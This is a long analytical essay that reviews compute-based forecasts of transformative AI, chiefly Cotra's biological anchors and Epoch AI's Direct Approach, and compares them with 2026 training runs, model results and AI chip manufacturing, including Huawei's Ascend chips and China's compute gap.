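The best-known estimate is *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), which Ajeya Cotra wrote at Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker behind Carlsmith's report. TAI stands for transformative AI, which would raise world economic growth from about 3% a year to about 30%. Cotra pictured a system that could do almost everything remote workers do, especially research, so her target is close to the test of paid remote work. She made six estimates of the computation needed to train such a system with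 2020 methods, basing them on biological quantities she called anchors.

The lifetime anchor is the lowest:

10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 10⁹ seconds (about 32 years) = 10²⁴ FLOP

Cotra thought a machine would probably need about a thousand times more. OpenAI's GPT-3 learned from 300 billion tokens, which would take a person about 100 lifetimes to read. AlphaStar, a DeepMind system that plays the video game StarCraft, practised for the equivalent of 10,000 lifetimes. Babies may also be born with useful expectations about faces, objects and language that a machine would have to acquire.

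The evolution anchor is the highest. It adds up the computation in every nervous system since the first animals with neurons. Cotra assumed that the average ancestor was about as simple as a nematode, a tiny worm, and that 10²¹ of them were alive at any time:

10²¹ animals × 10⁴ FLOP per second each × 10¹⁶ seconds = 10⁴¹ FLOP

Most of Cotra's weight went to three neural network anchors between these extremes. They start from a model about as powerful as a brain and estimate its training needs from the way existing networks learn:

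training compute = F × H × D

F is the computation for each second of experience. Cotra set it at 10¹⁶ FLOP, ten times her figure for the brain, because she expected systems designed by people to be less efficient than the brain. D is the number of examples, which grows roughly as the number of parameters to the power of 0.8. For her median model, with 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, D is about 22 trillion.

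H is the horizon length, the amount of experience needed to judge whether the model did well. This is about a second for predicting the next word, but it may be minutes for learning to handle customer calls and years for learning to master unfamiliar skills. Cotra called H her biggest source of uncertainty. With a horizon of 32 seconds, the product is 10¹⁶ × 32 × 2.2 × 10¹³ ≈ 7 × 10³⁰ FLOP, close to the 10³¹ she gives for short horizons. Her medium horizon is a thousand times longer, and her long horizon is a thousand times longer again. Each step raises the estimate about 3,000-fold.

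The sixth anchor, the genome, also assumes a horizon of years, but its model has only about 750 million parameters, one for each byte in the human genome.

| Anchor | Typical horizon | Median training compute (FLOP, 2020 methods) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | not used | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 32 seconds | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | 5 years | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 9 hours | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
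| Neural network, long horizon | 1 year | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | not used | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any anchor | | | 10% |

Cotra chose the weights by judgement. She gave the lifetime anchor little weight because a company could already have afforded such a training run and would have had a huge incentive to try it. She therefore ruled out anything below 10²³ FLOP, the amount used to train AlphaStar, and discounted values up to 10²⁷ FLOP, which raised the anchor's median from 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ FLOP. The genome anchor has a similar problem. A mouse's genome is about as large as a human's, so by the same reasoning a model that learns new video games the way a person does should have cost about $2 million to train, but nobody had trained one.

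At the other end of the range, she expected developers to be more efficient than evolution, which used needlessly large populations and a noisy signal of success. She put about an 80% chance on a long-horizon network, or something that needed less computing, being enough.

### From operations to a date near 2050

Cotra then estimated when a developer could afford the training run. She estimated that a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020 and that this amount would double every 2.5 years. She expected better algorithms to halve the computing required about as often. In a later discussion of the forecast, she expected spending to rise quickly from a low level, reach tens of billions of dollars per model by the 2040s or 2050s, and then grow more slowly.

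A rough calculation with the medium-horizon anchor shows how these assumptions lead to 2050. Twelve doublings in thirty years give a factor of about 4,100. Algorithmic progress would cut the requirement from 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP to 7 × 10³⁰, while a dollar would buy 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The run would then cost about $18 billion, within the budget Cotra expected for that year. Her full calculation, which used the whole range of requirements instead of one median, gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*.

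That result depends on better chips. If a dollar still bought only 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2050, the same run would cost $73 trillion. For this reason, the pseudonymous AI writer Nostalgebraist criticised the model as little more than an assumption that Moore's Law would continue.

Two years later, Cotra brought her median forward to about 2040. The most important reason she gave in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) was a lower bar for transformative AI. She had assumed it would have to automate most scientific research, but now thought automating most AI research would be enough, because the resulting systems could soon help automate the rest. Short horizons also looked more plausible to her because programming gives quick feedback and has plenty of training data. She added an anchor for a language model scaled up to roughly the size of a brain, with a horizon of one second.

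She also found that her starting figure for computation per dollar was nearly ten times too low. At her assumed pace, that correction alone equaled about eight years of hardware progress, although it reflected chips that already existed. Her other reasons for shortening her timeline included the continued success of scaling and the prospect that profits would attract more investment. Slow commercial use of language models was a small reason to lengthen it. Her new probabilities were 35% by 2036, 50% by 2040 and 60% by 2050. Yonatan Cale, commenting on Stein-Perlman's *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040* (2022), puts her figure for 2030 at about 15%.

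### Which assumption failed most?

Algorithms improved faster than Cotra's model assumed, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). In it, Scott Alexander draws on a report card by John Crox, who used Epoch AI's data to check Tom Davidson's 2023 extension of the model. Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and computation per dollar. But they expected algorithms to become 30% more efficient each year, and Epoch AI's figure is 200%, a threefold gain. In total, effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year, where they had expected 3.6-fold.

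The forecast for total growth was therefore too low by a factor of 3.0 a year. The forecast for algorithms was too low by a factor of 2.3, which leaves a factor of only 1.3 for everything else. Part of that remainder comes from longer training runs, which neither model included. Longer runs contributed about a third of the growth in training compute after 2018, according to Epoch AI's *Longest training run*.

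*Takeoff speeds update* (2025), a revision of Davidson's model with the same kind of data, reports a larger gap, with 12-fold growth against an expected 2.5-fold, a difference of a factor of 4.8. If algorithms again account for a factor of 2.3, physical computing accounts for the remaining factor of 2.1. Most of that must be spending, because hardware improved at about the expected rate. Algorithms are still the largest error, but by this comparison spending was almost as far off.

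Hardware held up best. Doubling every 2.5 years means growth of 32% a year, against the 49% that Epoch AI has measured since 2023.

Cotra had warned that algorithms were the part she had studied least. Her main source was a study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI, who found that the computation needed to match a 2012 image classifier had halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers could not optimise directly for a task that no system could yet do. Later research suggested instead that progress is fast at the frontier and slow on easy tasks, where researchers have already found most of the savings.

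This error also changes how much the forecast depends on chips. In the calculation for 2050, hardware and algorithms together made training about 17 million times cheaper. If algorithms improved threefold a year, they could achieve the same reduction in about 15 years without any improvement in chips. This assumes that algorithms can sustain that pace. Nostalgebraist's criticism applies more to the growth rates Cotra chose than to her method.

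### An upper limit from prediction error

Epoch AI's Direct Approach bases its estimate on measurements of language models instead of brains. In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) reason that a model can do a job if an expert cannot tell its work from a competent person's. They then estimate how much training would make the two indistinguishable over a text of a given length.

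A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and its loss measures how surprised it is, on average, by the token that a human writer actually chose. Some surprise is unavoidable because people are not perfectly predictable. The rest, called reducible loss, measures how far the model's predictions differ from the way people write. Scaling laws describe how it falls as training compute grows. In the law that DeepMind fitted to its Chinchilla experiments in 2022, with the best balance of model size and data,

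reducible loss ≈ 1,070 × C^(−0.154)

where C is training compute in FLOP.

Now suppose a judge reads a text and starts with even odds that a machine wrote it. Each token adds a little evidence, on average about as much as the reducible loss. To become 90% sure, the judge needs odds of 9 to 1, which takes ln 9 ≈ 2.2 units of evidence. An ideal judge would therefore need about 2.2 divided by the reducible loss, in tokens. People are slower because they miss most of the statistical clues. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* multiplies the length by a "slowdown" factor with a median of 53.1, which gives these results:

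| Training compute (FLOP) | Reducible loss per token | Tokens for an ideal judge | Tokens for a human judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | 0.155 | 14 | 750 |
| 10³⁰ | 0.027 | 83 | 4,400 |
| 10³⁵ | 0.0045 | 485 | 26,000 |
| 10⁴⁰ | 0.0008 | 2,800 | 150,000 |

By this calculation, a model trained with 10³⁰ FLOP could pass for a person over the length of a long article, one trained with 10³⁵ FLOP over a short thesis, and one trained with 10⁴⁰ FLOP over a book. In *A proposed method for forecasting AI*, Matthew Barnett's central estimate for transformative AI is 10³⁰ to 10³⁵ FLOP with 2022 algorithms, and he considers 10⁴⁰ FLOP a reasonable hard upper limit.

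The result is an upper limit because a system can do useful work without writing exactly like a particular person. A judge may recognise a machine by its choice of words even when its work is excellent. Epoch AI also lowers the probability of small compute requirements, because models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP had not transformed the economy.

The limit is very sensitive to its inputs. Because loss falls so slowly, imitating a text ten times as long takes about 3 million times as much training. Changing the slowdown factor by the same proportion has an equally large effect. Epoch AI based this factor on an internal poll and calls it perhaps the most subjective parameter. Moving from its 15th percentile, 9.84, to its 85th, 290, changes the training requirement by more than nine orders of magnitude.

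The law also assumes that there is enough human text. At 10³⁰ FLOP, the best balance of model size and data requires about 8 × 10¹⁵ tokens, roughly 2,500 times the 3.2 trillion that Nostalgebraist estimated were publicly available. The Direct Approach therefore gives a rough ceiling, and developers would have to find another way to reach human level well before using that much compute.

### The largest training runs so far

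Developers rarely publish their training compute. When they disclose too little for a direct calculation, Epoch AI infers it from benchmark scores, according to its *Models over 1e25 FLOP*. The largest known training run on Epoch AI's list in July 2026 used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 500 times the raw lifetime anchor. It produced Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI had released a year earlier.

If the largest training runs kept growing 5-fold a year after Grok 4, they would reach about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by the end of 2026. The true figure may be lower. The 100,000 Blackwell chips that Huang says trained OpenAI's Astra would perform about 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, if each is as fast as a B200 and runs 16-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation. With 8-bit arithmetic they would perform twice that.

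These are physical operations, while Cotra and Barnett gave their estimates in terms of 2020 and 2022 algorithms. Assuming a threefold algorithmic gain each year, the comparison looks like this:

| Training run | Physical FLOP | In 2020 terms | In 2022 terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (mid-2025) | 5 × 10²⁶ | 10²⁹ | 10²⁸ |
| Largest run at the end of 2026, on trend | 5 × 10²⁷ | 6 × 10³⁰ | 7 × 10²⁹ |

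Training Grok 4 already took more compute than Cotra's adjusted lifetime anchor of 10²⁸. A training run on the trend line would now fall a little short of both her short-horizon anchor, 10³¹, and the bottom of Barnett's central range, 10³⁰. Her medium-horizon anchor would still be about 5,000 times larger than that run.

With today's algorithms, the short-horizon anchor would take about 1.1 million B200s running for 90 days. That is a large number, but developers could reach it with chips from the 5 nm family. The medium-horizon anchor would take 3.4 billion B200s. Chips with 2.3 times the performance, the gain in energy efficiency that TSMC promises by 2029, would reduce that to 1.5 billion. If algorithms kept improving threefold each year, seven years of progress would reduce the 3.4 billion to about 1.6 million without any change in the chips.

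### Does biology constrain the answer?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest AI risk researchers, rejected Cotra's whole approach in 2021. His essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* opens with an imagined conversation with Hans Moravec, who in 1988 projected strong AI for about 2010. Yudkowsky argues that the amount of computing an AI needs depends on what its designers know, and that nobody can infer it from how much evolution used. He also expected researchers to find a better method before the existing ones became affordable, so he thought Cotra's dates were too late.

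Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of the criticism targeted assumptions Cotra had not made. His Cold Takes post *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* defends a more modest use of her figures. He argues that if known methods would work at some affordable scale, a better method can only bring the date forward, so the estimate still gives a likely upper limit on the wait.

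AI reached its present abilities sooner than Cotra forecast, which supports Yudkowsky on timing. But it did so mostly through more computation and steadily better algorithms, which supports much of Cotra's account of the mechanism, and Astral Codex Ten finds no change large enough to count as the new paradigm Yudkowsky expected. *Contra Alexander's half-defence of bio anchors* (2026) disputes this, arguing that letting models reason for longer changed how progress scales. It also criticises the arithmetic behind the anchors. Multiplying five rough guesses works well when each is wrong by a factor of two, because some errors cancel and the typical total error is less than fivefold. It fails if one of the guesses has no connection to reality, as the essay argues is true of the one involving nematodes.

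Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422* reports a more specific weakness that David Schneider-Joseph found. To judge how far AI would fall short of the brain's efficiency, Cotra compared artificial devices with their natural counterparts, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Most of these comparisons would have given nearly the same answer in 2000 or 2040. Yet she treats the result as the computing needed with 2020 algorithms and reduces it only for progress made since then. If the comparisons don't reflect the algorithms of 2020, there is no particular reason to start counting progress from that year.

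*Takeoff speeds update* makes a similar estimate with much less biology. It assumes that AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks and had taken about 10²⁷ FLOP to train, in 2022 terms. Davidson had estimated that going from automating 1% of tasks to 100% takes a millionfold increase in effective compute. On that scale, full automation needs about 2 × 10³² FLOP, compared with 10³⁶ in his original model. The new figure falls inside Barnett's central range. This agreement is encouraging, but the 2.5% is a guess, and the estimates are not fully independent because Davidson derived his millionfold gap partly from how animals' behaviour changes with brain size.

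### Is the range too wide to be useful?

The range is narrower in years than in operations because effective compute grows exponentially. Covering the 17 orders of magnitude between a lifetime and evolution would take 43 years at 2.5-fold growth a year, or about 17 years at 10.7-fold growth, but neither rate is certain to last that long. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* estimates that delays in moving data between and within chips limit a training run to between 3 × 10³⁰ and 10³² physical FLOP on current designs. To exceed that, developers would need different networks, shorter delays, better algorithms or a way to process more data in parallel.

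The way Cotra combined the anchors also drew criticism. In a 2020 review, summarised in *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors*, the economist David Roodman objected mainly to her "ecumenical" mixture of so many anchors. Cotra treated them as rival theories, at most one of which is right, so a weighted mixture that keeps their full spread makes sense, but it also makes the forecast depend heavily on her weights. If the anchors were instead independent measurements of one quantity, combining them would give a narrower estimate than any of them alone.

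Alexander replies that the extremes hardly matter, because the estimate barely changes if only the medium-horizon anchor is kept. That makes the result less sensitive to the nematodes, but it doesn't show that the medium-horizon anchor is right. He also considers the short-horizon anchor refuted, since AI can already do tasks that take people far longer than seconds. Here he seems to confuse how long a task takes with how long feedback takes to arrive in training. Models that learned mostly by predicting the next token can now do work that takes people hours, which is evidence that short-horizon training goes further than Cotra expected.

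The forecast was too confident, despite its wide range. It gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the median that Alexander now considers typical. Marius Hobbhahn pointed out in 2022 that Cotra allowed for great uncertainty about the computing requirement but used single values for the rates at which hardware and algorithms would improve. One of those rates turned out to be badly wrong, which made the forecast too confident.

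*XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* reran the Direct Approach with predictions about spending and algorithms from a forecasting tournament. The model still implied transformative AI by 2070, although the forecasters themselves had put the chance of that below 20%. They therefore disagreed with Epoch AI mostly about whether computation on that scale would be enough, and a wide range of training estimates cannot settle that question.

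### What counts as training compute?

Training used to consist almost entirely of learning to predict text, a stage now called pretraining. Developers have since added large amounts of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. They also let models reason at length before answering. Both methods can improve a system without a larger pretraining run, so a single figure for training compute is a weaker guide to a system's abilities than it was in 2020.

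*Contra Alexander's half-defence of bio anchors* cites an estimate that training GPT-5 took 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 2.5 times as much as GPT-4 and less than the older GPT-4.5. Each earlier generation of GPT had used about a hundred times as much compute as the one before. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) suggests that OpenAI was getting more from reinforcement learning than from further pretraining. It is uncertain how much compute GPT-5's reinforcement learning used, and the 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP estimate allows for anything from 10% to 200% of the pretraining compute.

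This is a serious problem for the Direct Approach, whose scaling law covers only the imitation of text. A model that learns from success can become better than the people it first imitated, and prediction error doesn't show when that happens. Cotra's formula is better suited to this because a task with hours between the first action and the reward has a horizon of hours. Her 2022 anchor for a scaled-up language model also allowed for reinforcement learning, as long as it needed far less data than pretraining.

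Longer reasoning can replace only some of the training. A reader pointed out in reply to the *Contra* essay that the cost of reasoning rises with every task and can soon exceed the cost of hiring a person. Developers pay for training once, however many copies they run, so a forecast needs to include both the cost of training and the cost of reasoning.

The final training run is also a small part of what a developer spends on computing. A discussion of *Takeoff speeds update* cites estimates that GPT-4.5 cost about $400 million to train, while OpenAI spent $7 billion on computing in 2024, including experiments and serving customers. At the same ratio, the company behind the $18 billion run in the calculation for 2050 would spend about $300 billion on computing.

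## What has AI achieved without chips below 2 nm?

Estimates of how much computing power human-level AI needs differ by many orders of magnitude. The abilities of AI systems on existing chips are firmer evidence, because an ability shown on a 3 nm chip does not require a smaller one.

### The chips behind today's models

The leading AI chips come from TSMC's 5 nm and 3 nm families, with one recent exception.

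| Chip | Designer | Process for the logic |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100, H200) and Blackwell (B200, B300) | Nvidia | 4 nm-class, part of the 5 nm family |
| TPUv6 | Google | 5 nm |
| Trainium2 | Amazon | 5 nm |
| TPUv7 | Google | 3 nm |
| MI350 series | AMD | 3 nm |
| Rubin | Nvidia | 3 nm (N3P) |
| MI455X | AMD | 2 nm (N2), with some parts on 3 nm |

The first five rows are based on a study of chip supply by Epoch AI. Nvidia was already shipping Rubin to OpenAI, Microsoft and the cloud company CoreWeave when AMD launched its rival chip in July 2026, according to The Next Web's *AMD unveils Helios rack and MI455X accelerator*.

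That rival, the MI455X, is the exception. AMD's specification lists both 2 nm and 3 nm processes, and the hardware site ServeTheHome explains that the 2 nm process is for the dies that do the arithmetic. *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand* (Kovar, 2026) reports that AMD began shipping the chip in volume in the third quarter. Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle have switched on their first racks, and AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, says customers are running their latest models on them.

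So 2 nm chips now help run current models, but they arrived too late to do much of the training for models released by November. A16 is only now entering production, so nobody can have trained a model on it. Huang linked Astra to Blackwell, and other developers' models released by November must also have been trained mostly on chips from 3 nm or older processes, because no AI chips from a more advanced process were available before July.

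The MI455X also gives an early idea of how much a newer process helps. AMD (2026) estimates that a rack of these chips produces up to 30% more tokens per dollar than a rack of Nvidia's 3 nm Rubin chips. The estimate is probably generous, since AMD sells the chips and assumed future rental prices. AMD also measured 34 times as many tokens per second as on its 3 nm chip, the MI355X. The newer process can explain very little of that increase, since TSMC promises only 18% more speed and 1.15 times the density from N3E to N2P.

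### Paid work

The Remote Labor Index comes close to the first test of human-level AI, which is doing paid remote work. AI agents attempt real freelance projects, such as architectural drawings, animations, data analysis and web apps. Human evaluators compare each result with a paid professional's work, and the score is the share of projects where the AI's version is at least as good.

The best agent scored 2.5% when the index appeared in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which had better scaffolding (the software that lets a model use tools and work through a long task). In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

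Astra's lower score is more useful for judging chips. If Huang is right, Astra was trained on chips from the process family Nvidia was already using in 2022, yet it scored eight times as high as the best agent of a year earlier. Better results also don't always take longer. OpenAI reports that on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of tasks on a desktop computer, Astra scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes.

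With a score of 41.3%, AI still fell short of the professional's work on nearly six projects in ten. Epoch AI reached a similar conclusion after testing models on jobs its own staff do regularly, including graphic design and planning research projects. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded the output by the standards they apply to people. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. In February, a colleague had tried to hand over his own tasks to AI, and it failed all of them.

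In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models in November. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, met the standard Epoch sets for an employee. Partial marks can make a system look closer to doing a job than it is, because an employer given a report that is two-thirds right still has to find and fix the other third.

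Today's models come closer to meeting a looser definition of AGI. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) defines it as an AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people can do with a computer. This definition leaves out most jobs, which also involve other people and the physical world. Mollick, who used Fable 5.2 before its release, calls it "almost" AGI. He finds that it still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks, but no longer because of simple errors or hallucinations.

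### Research and mathematics

The evidence on the second test, replacing the best AI researchers, is less direct. Epoch AI's trials include planning research, and a model that can't do that to an employee's standard seems unlikely to replace the best researchers at a leading lab. But AI systems' abilities are uneven, and some have now done mathematical research that no person had managed.

On 20 November 2026, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the Lean community certified it the next day. Alpöge guided the approach but told the writer Zvi Mowshowitz that "Claude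 far outpaced me near the finish line".

In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. They proved that the equations for fluid flow can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of Buckmaster's unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen.

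The agents worked for 880,000 hours in total, which would take one person about 440 years at 2,000 hours a year. If each agent needed 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, Carlsmith's central estimate for the human brain, running all 10,000 would take 12,500 H100s at 40% utilisation with 8-bit arithmetic. OpenAI's actual use could have been higher or lower, but the example shows how a developer can far exceed one person's output by running more copies on ordinary chips.

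Current systems fail the third test, which requires beating experts at virtually all tasks. They outperform experts in parts of mathematics but do worse than competent professionals on most freelance projects.

### The abilities that are still missing

These results show that AI can do original mathematical research and a large share of freelance work without smaller transistors. If human-level AI does need them, it must be for abilities that current systems lack, such as doing an ordinary job reliably from beginning to end.

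Those abilities could be much harder to train. Lean can check a proof automatically, so a system can keep trying for as long as its developer will pay. An architect's client may give an opinion only after days of work, and the opinion may be vague. In Cotra's model, slow or vague feedback means a longer horizon, and each thousandfold increase in horizon length raises her estimate of training compute about 3,000-fold. Success in mathematics is therefore weak evidence that the same chips can be used to train a good AI architect. The rise in Remote Labor Index scores is better evidence, because the index's projects include architecture and few of them can be checked automatically.

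Even if AI needed 3,000 times more computing, the next few chip processes would not be essential, because the 2.3-fold efficiency gain that TSMC promises by 2029 would close very little of that gap. The benchmark scores do not show whether the AI's work costs less than the freelancer's.

### Huawei's chips on a 7 nm-class process

China provides a partial test of AI development without the newest processes. US export controls keep Chinese manufacturers from buying the machines that print ch patterns with extreme ultraviolet light. SMIC, the country's leading chip manufacturer, has to use older machines with longer-wavelength light. These cannot print the finest patterns in one exposure, so SMIC prints them in several passes. Each pass takes time, costs money and has to line up precisely with the others.

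SMIC's best process in mass production, N+3, fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as TSMC's N3P (224 million), according to Epoch AI. Its next process, N+4, should raise that by about 20%. Epoch AI expects SMIC to get no further than the equivalent of 5 nm this decade.

Huawei, China's largest designer of AI chips, relies increasingly on SMIC to make its Ascend series. The newest model, the Ascend 950, has two dies of about 400 square millimetres each. Together they have about as much silicon as the H100, whose single die measures 814 square millimetres by Nvidia's specifications. The Ascend performs 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second, half as many as the H100, which came out four years earlier. Because the two chips have nearly the same area, the gap comes from the Ascend's older process and from differences in design and power.

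The gap with Nvidia's current chips is larger. A B300 is 6.75 times as fast as an Ascend 950 at 4-bit arithmetic. But the B300 has two dies of about 850 square millimetres each, or about 2.1 times as much silicon, which leaves a factor of 3.2 to explain. The B300 is made on a 4 nm-class process rather than the denser N3P, so transistor density must account for less than a factor of two. The rest comes from circuit design, clock speed and power.

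An older process is less of a disadvantage when memory is the bottleneck. Epoch AI assumes that the Ascend 950DT, the version with faster memory, costs about $20,000 and the B300 costs $40,000. At those prices, the B300 offers 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar, but both chips offer the same memory bandwidth per dollar. The Ascend could therefore be about as good a purchase for decoding, which depends mainly on memory bandwidth, though in practice Nvidia's better software probably gives its chips an advantage.

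### More chips and more electricity

Huawei makes up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 system links 384 Ascend 910C chips, an earlier model, while Nvidia's standard rack links 72 Blackwell chips. Each 910C is about a third as fast as a Blackwell, according to SemiAnalysis, so the whole system comes out ahead:

384/72 × 1/3 ≈ 1.8

It takes up 16 racks instead of one, and each chip can exchange data with the others at 0.4 terabytes per second, compared with 0.9 in Nvidia's rack. Huawei plans to connect 8,192 chips in its next system, but they can't all communicate at full speed at the same time. Messages between distant chips will have to share connections, which may delay them. Software can reduce the problem by assigning work that requires heavy communication to chips that are close together. The system should suit models that divide their parameters among many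 small sub-networks and use only a few of them for each token, since these models can run across many chips that exchange very short messages.

Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia shows how much electricity this approach takes. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, studied satellite images of the site. Chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so Cottier and Bye used the number, type and size of the cooling units on each building to work out how much power its computers could use. Four buildings had enough cooling for AI, with a combined capacity of 286 megawatts. Cottier and Bye inferred which buildings were running from water vapour above a cooling tower and coloured streaks around moving fans.

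They then used sales data to estimate which chips Huawei had available to fill the three working buildings. They estimated about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, equivalent to 81,000 H100s. The method has many uncertain steps, and their 90% confidence interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000. Horinger is probably one of the largest AI data centres in China, but it has only 7% of the capacity of the largest in the world, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

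The gap in electricity is smaller. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the power for computing equipment at 170 megawatts, and Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) gives about 946 megawatts for Colossus 2. Horinger therefore uses 18% as much power for 7% as much computing:

| | H100-equivalents | Megawatts for computing equipment | H100-equivalents per megawatt |
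|---|---|---|---|
| Horinger | 81,000 | 170 | about 480 |
| Colossus 2 | about 1.13 million | 946 | about 1,200 |

By this estimate, Huawei needs about 2.5 times as much electricity for the same work. One process step, from TSMC's 7 nm family to its 5 nm family, would account for a factor of about 1.4, assuming the usual 30% power saving. The remaining factor of about 1.8 comes from better design and differences between the two sites. Nvidia's efficiency gain from the A100 to the B200 divides between process and design in a similar way.

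China can supply this extra power more easily than most countries because it has abundant electricity. The next generation of chips may not reduce the extra power needed by much. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach 141,000 H100-equivalents on 351 megawatts in early 2028, partly by using Ascend 950 chips, which would be slightly less computing per megawatt than today.

Even so, Horinger has a lot of computing power compared with the brain-based estimates. At 40% utilisation, it could run about 64,000 copies of an AI that needed 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Using 16-bit arithmetic, it could perform Grok 4's training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the largest on Epoch AI's July list, in about six months, or in a year at 20% utilisation.

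### Chinese models on Ascend chips

Chinese developers have had more success running models on Huawei's Ascend chips than training models on them. DeepSeek, one of the country's leading AI companies, released a preview of its V4 model in April 2026 and said it had optimised the model for Ascend. Huawei announced support for V4 on its Ascend 950 systems. Reuters later reported that Ascend chips had played some part in the work, according to Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*.

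DeepSeek had earlier tried to train a model called R2 on Ascend chips, but could not complete a training run even after Huawei sent engineers to help, Epoch AI reports. It then went back to Nvidia chips. Epoch AI blames Huawei's CANN, the software developers use to control the chips, which is far less mature than Nvidia's equivalent, CUDA. In another analysis, Epoch AI warns that Chinese chips are further behind Western ones in use than their specifications suggest.

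The delivery company Meituan makes the boldest claim for domestic hardware. It says it trained a model with a trillion parameters on 50,000 Chinese accelerators. A rough calculation suggests that the chips would have been fast enough. If each had half the speed of an H100 and the cluster reached only 20% utilisation, it would perform 5 × 10¹⁸ 16-bit operations per second. Suppose the model uses 50 billion of its parameters on each token and learned from 20 trillion tokens:

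6 × (5 × 10¹⁰) × (2 × 10¹³) = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That would take the cluster two weeks. The number of parameters used on each token and the amount of text are assumptions, and a model that used all trillion parameters on every token would take 20 times as long. Keeping 50,000 chips working together without failures would have been harder, and DeepSeek's attempt suggests that Chinese systems have been weakest at this.

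DeepSeek still plans to use Ascend chips, and intends to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs at a data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to people familiar with the plan cited in TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). At half the computing power of an H100 each, they would provide about as much computing power as Horinger does now. They would also use half of the roughly 320,000 that Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce this year.

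Chinese AI developers still use Nvidia chips when they can get them, so the quality of their models can't show how much an older process holds back AI. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that about 10% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has gone to China, counting chips made there, and 72% to the United States.

### Process, yield, memory and export controls

China is short of computing power for several reasons, and its chipmaking process is not the main one. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026 and Nvidia to produce 5.9 million AI chips. Nvidia's chips are also nearly seven times as powerful on average, so Huawei's would provide less than 4% as much total computing power.

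**Memory** currently limits how many chips Huawei can make. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, had already identified HBM as the bottleneck in September 2025. Huawei has since drawn on stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM, and it has designed one version of the Ascend 950 to use slower memory. Epoch AI also calculated what Huawei could produce with Chinese HBM alone and compared the result with Nvidia's output:

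| Year | Nvidia's lead in usable HBM | Lead in computing per gigabyte of HBM | Combined lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 73-fold | 2.7-fold | about 200-fold |
| 2028 | 11-fold | 9-fold | about 100-fold |

On a logarithmic scale, memory accounts for about 80% of the 2026 gap and about half of the 2028 gap. The manufacturing process mainly affects the other factor, computing power per gigabyte of memory. Even if the process accounts for a factor of two, which would match TSMC's lead in density, that is only 13% of the gap in 2026 and 15% in 2028.

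The process has further effects through **yield**, the share of dies that work. If defects fall at random on a wafer, the chance that a die has none is

yield ≈ e^(−D × A)

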